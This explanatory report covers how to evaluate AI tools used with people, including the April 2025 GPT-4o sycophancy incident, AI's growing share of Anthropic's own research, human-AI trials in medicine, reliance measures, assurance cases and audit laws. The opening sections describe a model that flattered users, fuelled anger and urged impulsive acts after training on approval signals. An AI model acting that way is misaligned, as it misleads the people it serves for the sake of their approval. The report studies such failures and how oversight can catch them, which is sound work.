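On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the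 previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI rates answers during training by combining signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

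As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.3 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall. If the weights change to 70% and 30%, it scores 0.02 higher, and optimisation starts to push the model towards flattery. Testing each signal alone would not reveal this shift, because only the weights have changed.

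OpenAI ran several checks before launch, but none stopped the update. Its automated tests of behaviour mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the test and trial results looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

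The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the company had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the training signal.

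OpenAI had a principle against sycophancy but no launch test of whether the model complied with it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on the subject.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the trial with users looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These promises are sensible, but the account is OpenAI's own. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

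The benefits tool's provider could easily repeat the mistake. If it rewarded the model whenever a caseworker approved a draft letter without changes, it would train the model to write whatever a busy caseworker will approve. She would probably approve a letter that confirms her suspicions more readily than one that sends her back to the file. The claimant, whom the letter affects most, has no way to rate it.

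### How much of the development AI does itself

AI systems now do much more in model development than rate answers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In September, it published an index of that share.

The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any person in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

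"Leads" covers both cases where the supervising researcher is in the loop and cases where they are only on the loop, so a rise in the index could come from either.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. A model that overestimates AI's contribution would probably have done so in February too, so the rise since then is probably more reliable than the 26% figure itself. Anthropic could check the figure by having staff rate a random sample of tasks before they see the model's ratings.

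Even an accurate index would leave out a lot. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a wider set of measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also want to know whether automation speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work, and whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers were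 still in control.

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. People may be poor judges of their own speed. Even if the estimate is right, the company's models may not improve 12 times faster, because staff may still have to wait for computers or colleagues.

METR's findings fit the index but don't confirm it, since a rate of progress differs from a share of work. Outsiders also can't fully check the findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this was a drawback. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other companies speed up too. He also noted METR's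 conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

People at Anthropic increasingly direct and check the work instead of doing it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites company figures showing that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 Claude was producing code faster than people could review it. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, ask them to look less closely, or give some of the reviewing to another model. If it chose the last option, it would need evidence that people catch more mistakes with the model's help than without it, as would a provider that gives its raters an AI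 critic.

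## Testing people and machine together before use

Once training ends, the provider can report how often its model is right, but the benefits office needs to know how often its caseworkers will be right when they use the model. The two figures can differ widely because a caseworker chooses what to tell the model and what to do with its answer.

A study led by researchers at the University of Oxford found such a gap in medicine, where health authorities are considering chatbots as patients' first point of contact. A strategy paper from Britain's NHS called this a "new gateway to the healthcare system". In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised controlled trial. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, they recruited 1,298 people in Great Britain and gave each of them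 one of ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy. The trial mainly found that the models' clinical knowledge did not carry over to conversations with real people.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes gave them misleading or incorrect information. Bean and colleagues concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care. They also found that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the difficulties that arise with human users, so a provider can't replace human testers with a second model playing the patient.

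Thirty conversations are too few to show which fault was more common. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, whereas a real patient can feel where it hurts. A newer model might prompt people for the details they leave out, but only another test with people can show whether it does and whether they then answer correctly.

An assistant can score well on complete questions even though the people using it make the right decision much less often, as an invented example shows. Suppose the office's chat assistant answers 95% of questions correctly when a caseworker gives it every relevant fact, but only 40% when a fact is missing. Caseworkers include every fact 60% of the time, so the assistant answers 73% of their questions correctly (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40%). Suppose they then act on 80% of its correct answers, and work out the right decision themselves in 20% of the cases where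 it is wrong. They make the right decision in about 64% of cases.

Raising the assistant's score on complete questions from 95% to 99% would add only about one percentage point to that result, while a form that required caseworkers to enter every fact would add 13 points.

### The three-arm test

A three-arm test measures the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same kind of case. The office needs all three arms to tell augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either one alone.

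Suppose the provider offers the office a new version of its tool that shows a verdict of "error" or "no error" whenever a caseworker opens a claim. The office first chooses old claims for which a second reader has established the correct outcome without seeing any verdict. The provider has to confirm that it did not train the model on these claims. About half should contain an error, so that a caseworker can't score well by always giving the same answer. There should also be enough unusual claims, such as those from people with irregular incomes, to count the results on them separately.

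The people in the test should be the ones who will use the tool, but this is rare in published experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used novices, usually crowdworkers, and about seven used a simulated AI system. People are also less likely to accept a wrong answer when getting it right is worth the effort, as with an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a stranger's tweet. A caseworker who knows that no real claimant will lose money may therefore check less carefully in a test than she would at work.

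To run the test, the office can divide the claims into two sets, A and B. Half of the caseworkers read set A without the tool and set B with it, and the other half do the reverse. This way, caseworkers read every claim both with and without the tool, but nobody reads the same claim twice. The office also runs the tool on every claim with no caseworker involved.

The test must include enough claims on which the tool is wrong. If the tool were right on 95% of claims, a test of 100 would include only five mistakes for caseworkers to notice. The office can add more of these claims and correct for the extra ones afterwards, but if it adds too many, caseworkers will keep finding mistakes and become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

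For each arm, the office records accuracy, time per claim, missed errors and false alarms, and compares the mistakes across groups of claimants. Extra time per claim can offset a gain in accuracy. If reading a verdict and its reasons raises the time per claim from 10 minutes to 12, caseworkers who used to read 100 claims a week will read about 83.

The head of payments should write down and date the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The pass mark might require caseworkers with the tool to get at least five more claims right per hundred than caseworkers alone, and to keep at least half of their correct answers when the tool contradicts them. It might also require that reading time rise by no more than 10% and that false alarms not become more common for people with irregular incomes.

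### Measuring reliance on 100 claims

To measure reliance, the office needs to know what the caseworker thought before she saw the tool's verdict. So she reads the claim, gives an answer, sees the verdict and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments. Suppose that over 100 claims, her first answer is right on 70 and the tool is right on 80.

| Her first answer | Tool's verdict | Her final answer | Claims |
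|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

She and the tool disagree on 30 claims. On 20 of these, only the tool is right, and she switches to its answer on 14. On the other 10, only she is right, and she gives way on 4. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out formulas for the usual measures, which give these results:

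| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: final answers that are right | (60 + 14 + 6) / 100 | 80% |
| Agreement fraction: final answers that match the tool's | (60 + 14 + 4 + 10) / 100 | 88% |
| Switch fraction: disagreements in which she adopts the tool's answer | (14 + 4) / 30 | 60% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | (14 + 6) / 30 | 67% |
| Relative AI reliance: how often she switches when only the tool is right | 14 / 20 | 70% |
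| Relative self-reliance: how often she keeps her answer when only she is right | 6 / 10 | 60% |

Only relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. The switch fraction doesn't, because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. For example, a person who switched to the AI's answer 18 times, for a switch fraction of 60%, would score 88 if all 18 switches were to right answers, but 68 if 10 were to wrong ones.

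The two measures have to be used together. A caseworker who always followed the tool would have perfect relative AI reliance and no relative self-reliance, and would score 80. One who always ignored it would have the reverse, and would score 70.

With the tool, the caseworker gets ten more claims right than she did alone, but no more than the tool would have got right by itself. She keeps six right answers that the tool would have lost, and rejects six right answers that it would have given her. To beat the tool, she would have to save more claims than she loses:

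relative self-reliance × claims where only she is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × claims where only the tool is right

In her case both sides equal 6. If she kept 8 of her 10 right answers and changed nothing else, the pair would score 82.

If the tool were right more often, she would score higher but do worse than the tool alone. Her final answer is right on 74 of the 80 claims where the tool is right (92.5%), and on 6 of the 20 where it is wrong (30%). Suppose the office had added extra mistakes to the test, and the tool is right on 90% of ordinary claims. If she behaved the same way on those claims, she would be right on 0.9 × 92.5% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 86%, compared with 90% for the tool alone.

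A hundred claims are too few to measure these differences precisely. The 95% confidence interval for her ten-point gain over working alone runs from about 2 points to 18, so the office can't be sure the true gain is at least the required five. She could be anywhere from about seven points better to seven points worse than the tool alone. Testing about 500 claims would narrow that range to three points either way. The office would also need to test several caseworkers, because one may be unusually good at spotting the tool's mistakes.

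Researchers also disagree about which of these outcomes count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view that counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. On that view, she over-relied on 14 of the tool's 20 mistakes, or 70%. But on 10 of those 14 she had made the same mistake before she saw the verdict, so the tool can't have caused it. Schemmer and colleagues leave those 10 claims out, and by their method she gave way wrongly on 4 of the other 10. Under a third scheme, by Cabitza and colleagues, the 14 claims on which she rightly switched to the tool's verdict count as "beneficial over-reliance". An office told that a tool has "low over-reliance" should ask how the provider counted it.

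Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept advice, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved reliance. If the finished tool will show its verdict as soon as a claim opens, the office should run the combined arm that way to get the score, and use the decide-first version to find out why the score is high or low.

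### Trust questionnaires and observed behaviour

Asking caseworkers whether they trust the tool takes much less work than testing them with it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) includes a typical questionnaire, in which people rate six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI". Another statement, that people can rely on the AI to do its best every time, doesn't suit software, because software makes no effort.

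Answers to such questions are poor evidence that a person relies on a system appropriately. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, and it may agree with her when both are wrong. In the example, a caseworker who accepted every verdict and one who switched to the tool's verdict only when it was right could both answer 6 out of 7.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. Trust in a particular tool at a particular moment may be a better predictor than this personality trait. *Adjust for Trust* proposes that people with high trust in a system will accept more of its wrong answers. If so, a very high trust rating from caseworkers should worry the office unless the tool is very accurate.

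The questionnaires have problems too. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested the most commonly used one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. In the study, 1,485 people observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The questionnaire's designers meant it to measure a single quality running from distrust to trust, but the answers fitted better when trust and distrust were treated as separate qualities. A caseworker might trust the tool's arithmetic but distrust the tool because she suspects managers use it to monitor her. Averaging her answers would give a middling score that hides both her trust and her distrust.

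Researchers often write their own questions about trust instead. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) warns that nobody has tested whether these questions measure trust, and that results from different sets are hard to compare.

A questionnaire can still help the office find out who dislikes the tool, and why. It is most useful when compared with the same person's behaviour. If a caseworker reports low trust but changes her answer to match the tool's nearly every time they disagree, she may be short of time or afraid of having to justify overruling it. More training on how the tool works would not solve either problem.

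### The assurance case

By this point the office has test results, the provider's data records and perhaps a questionnaire. An assurance case uses them to argue in writing that a system is fit for a particular use. Engineers developed the practice for facilities such as nuclear plants and oil platforms, where a failure can kill many people. A case has three parts: a claim that could be false, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, including the argument's assumptions.

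Suppose the office's main claim is that caseworkers can use the tool's verdicts for the next year without making worse decisions or treating any group of claimants unfairly. The argument breaks it down into smaller claims, all of which must hold:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide better with the tool | 80 right answers with it, 70 without | One caseworker and 100 claims; the true gain may be only 2 points |
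| Caseworkers notice many of its mistakes | She kept 6 of the 10 right answers it contradicted | She had to decide before she saw the verdict |
| It does not shift mistakes onto people with irregular incomes | False alarms for each group, with and without the tool | The test may include few such claims |
| Next year's claims will resemble those in the test | Counts by type of claim | Benefit rules may change in the spring |

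The last column is the most useful because it shows the office what to check next, but people who want the tool approved have the least reason to fill it in. In 2006, a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. He criticised the manufacturer, the Ministry of Defence and the company that had acted as independent adviser, so involving an outsider does not guarantee a serious check.

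Any of three parties can assess such a case for the benefits office. The provider can easily test the AI alone, but it wants to sell the tool and usually has no caseworkers. The office, as deployer, can use its own staff and claims to test caseworkers with and without the tool, but the manager who bought it may not want bad news. An independent auditor has less to gain from a pass, if her fee does not depend on the result, but she sees only what the provider and the office show her.

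### What an auditor can and cannot see

Illinois has written some of these conditions into law. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which will require developers of the most powerful AI models to pay for an independent audit every year. The act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. From January 2028, an auditor will check whether they have substantially complied with the law. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

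The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bars the company from making payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company may make her read them on its premises, and may restrict her from taking notes or keeping copies. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they make it harder for her to check a figure later or have a colleague repeat the analysis. The audit provisions don't mention a right to run tests on the model, though an auditor could argue that she needs one.

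The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the engrossed text, the company may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. Readers may therefore see the conclusion but not much of the evidence, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

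Commentators differ on how deep these audits will go. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes them as a check that companies comply with their own standards. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, argues in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that AI audits, unlike most compliance exercises, involve difficult judgements about whether a model is safe and whether the safeguards work. The bill's engrossed text fits the narrower description better, because the auditor's report covers compliance, deviations and internal controls. A company could therefore pass by carrying out every test it had promised, even if the tests were poor.

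Cooley also warns clients that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it may become more careful about which doubts it puts in writing, and auditors rely mostly on written records.

California has passed a law regulating AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law's official digest, the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before offering or carrying out an audit the law covers. Registered auditors must avoid interests likely to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry for it. The news site CIO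 Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

The registry will be more useful for identifying auditors than for judging their competence because, as the digest describes it, auditors register by giving the state information and paying a fee. The legislature also weakened one of the rules on independence. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them only while they are taking part in the audit, which gives an auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward a reason to be lenient.

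The benefits office would not learn from either law whether its caseworkers use the tool well. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks at very large companies, so their reports would contain nothing about caseworkers. The office could commission its own audit and write the auditor's access into its contract with the provider. The auditor should see the answers claim by claim, the dated pass mark and the instructions that caseworkers received, and should be able to run the tool on claims that the provider has never seen.

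If she sits beside the caseworkers for a day, they will probably question the verdicts more than they do when nobody is watching. So she should also ask for the logs from a few weeks of trial use, and check whether the caseworkers switched their answers more often, and decided faster, when she wasn't there.

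## People deciding with machine advice

When the benefits office puts its tool into use, it has to decide when caseworkers see the tool's answer, and whether they see it at all. The order matters because a caseworker who has read a verdict may no longer judge the claim as she would have without it. Four arrangements are common:

| Arrangement | In the benefits office | In its favour | Main weakness |
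|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | The verdict appears when a caseworker opens the claim | It is quick, and can point out something she would miss | She may stop looking once she has read it |
| Person's judgement first | She records a decision, then sees the verdict | Her first answer is independent, and the office can see where they disagree | It takes longer, and she may defend her first answer |
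| AI as second reader | She and the tool judge the claim separately, and a senior caseworker settles disagreements | Neither influences the other | Nobody takes a second look when both make the same mistake |
| Routing | The tool decides the claims it is sure about and sends her the rest | She spends her time where she can add most | Nobody reads the claims on which the tool is confident and wrong |

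Sometimes the advice has to come before the person has formed a judgment. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen while the doctor is still moving the camera. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used such software and 40.4% when they didn't. The gain came mostly from small adenomas.

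People with more time may prefer to decide first. In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany typically described forming their own view of a patient and then checking it with a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews cannot show whether that is true, since people may not notice when they have been persuaded.

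ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of breast screening, used AI as an extra reader alongside two radiologists, who read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and this worked better than two radiologists alone. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI and one radiologist did about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms.

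### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A person may accept a wrong suggestion or miss something because the machine did not point it out.

Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated the first kind with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez summarises. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

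These gaps overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the first figure in each pair. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a real screening system, and no patient was at risk. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below its level without advice.

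A smaller experiment showed the second kind of mistake. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean there was nothing to find. A caseworker might do the same with the parts of a form that the tool has not highlighted.

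Advice from people can cause the same problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an "AI system" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A note from a respected colleague may be as hard to overrule as a machine's score.

People also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts and let some of them watch a statistical model do the same. Those who watched the model were less willing to rely on it, even when they saw it outperform people. They seemed to lose confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

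The same person can make both errors. In the 100-claim test, the caseworker gave up four of her own right answers and rejected six right verdicts from the tool. A warning that the tool is often wrong might help her keep some of those four answers, but it could also lead her to reject more right verdicts.

### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, run within Sweden's national programme, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial included 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure with AI.

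The procedure combined several of the arrangements in the table. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots on the image. Hernström and colleagues told the radiologists to switch these marks on only after finishing their own reading, and to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

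Interval cancers are cancers that appear between one screening and the next, and a good screening programme should have few of them. The trial's main purpose was to count them, which took another two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
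|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups.

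Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did achieve its aim, which was to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 338 out of 420. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, because interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the 76 would probably have stayed unnoticed until the next screening or later. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, Sánchez points out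 that the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

MASAI tested one AI product in one country. Because it tested the whole procedure at once, it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the second reading of high-risk cases. It shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether there was synergy.

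### Radiologists, judges and doctors who gained less

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The researchers had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, and randomly varied whether they saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's medical history. Seeing the medical history did improve their average accuracy.

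The average concealed two opposite effects. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. A caseworker makes the second mistake, and counts one piece of evidence twice, if a high rent makes her suspicious of a claim and the tool's flag makes her more suspicious, when the tool flagged the claim because of the high rent.

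*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person before trial, and on what conditions. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received a score for the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit another crime. The score made little difference to the decisions overall. It may have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but the evidence for this was weak.

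*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a later analysis by some of the same researchers, found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. A judge who largely ignored the score may therefore have been right to do so.

Early results for doctors using language models were mixed. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed its correct answers, but the trial did not measure either. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in five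 written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, but doctors using it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra thought may account for some of the gain.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model on real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers there have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers an assistant that read the patient's record as the officer filled it in and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. The officers could ignore its alerts.

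The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. But the two groups of officers worked in a different mix of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

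Experts who read 2,000 of the records rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when the officer had the assistant. These ratings are weaker evidence than measures of patients' health, because an assistant that comments on records may improve what officers write down more than the care they give. Officers with the assistant were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly.

The alerts may explain part of this. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 918 to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 195 of the 1,000 in full and 573 in part, and ignored 232. The experts considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified. Officers may have had reasons the record did not show, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Even so, the pattern looks much more like rejecting good advice than automation bias.

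### Why screening gained

Sánchez suggests that AI helps when a person can easily check its output. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, and she can judge the spot in seconds. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This explanation fits the colonoscopy trial, where the software also pointed to a place, and the court, where the judge had no way to check whether a risk score was right for the person in front of him.

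But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists were also reading images, and the AI did not help them on average. Their AI gave a probability for each disease, which is harder to check than a marked spot. More importantly, it could help only if the radiologist used its advice well. In MASAI, part of the AI's contribution did not depend on how anyone responded to advice, because a score of 10 automatically sent the examination to a second radiologist.

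Reading mammograms also suits a machine. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Unlike people, software doesn't get tired of looking for something rare. And unlike a bail decision, a radiologist's suspicion can be confirmed or ruled out by further tests, so a mistaken one usually means some worry and another appointment for the woman.

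Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. MASAI counted cancers found, which the AI could affect directly. The Kenyan trial counted treatment failures, meaning patients who did not recover, and these occurred in about 2% of patients with or without the assistant. With so few failures, a trial of that size could easily miss a small benefit.

The benefits office resembles the screening programme in some ways. Most claims are correct, errors are hard to spot after the fiftieth form, and a phone call can settle many doubts. The office could make its tool more like the Swedish one by having it point to the two figures that don't match, instead of showing a score for the whole claim.

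### Explanations, confidence scores, delays and training

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that an AI's explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, although designers often hope they will help people spot the AI's mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which the format of a language model's advice had a large effect. Doctors who saw the model's standard answer to a radiology case scored 5 percentage points higher than doctors with no advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, but either of these differences from the no-advice group could be due to chance.

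*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* gives a plausible account of when explanations work. When participants solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations made them less likely to accept its wrong answers if the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. By that standard, "the form gives the rent as £900 and the landlord's letter gives £750" is a more useful explanation for a caseworker than "high score because of rent, household size and length of claim", which is poor because she cannot tell from it whether the score is right.

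A confidence score shows a caseworker the tool's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that such scores helped people follow an AI more often when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A low score helps a caseworker only if she has relevant knowledge that the tool lacks.

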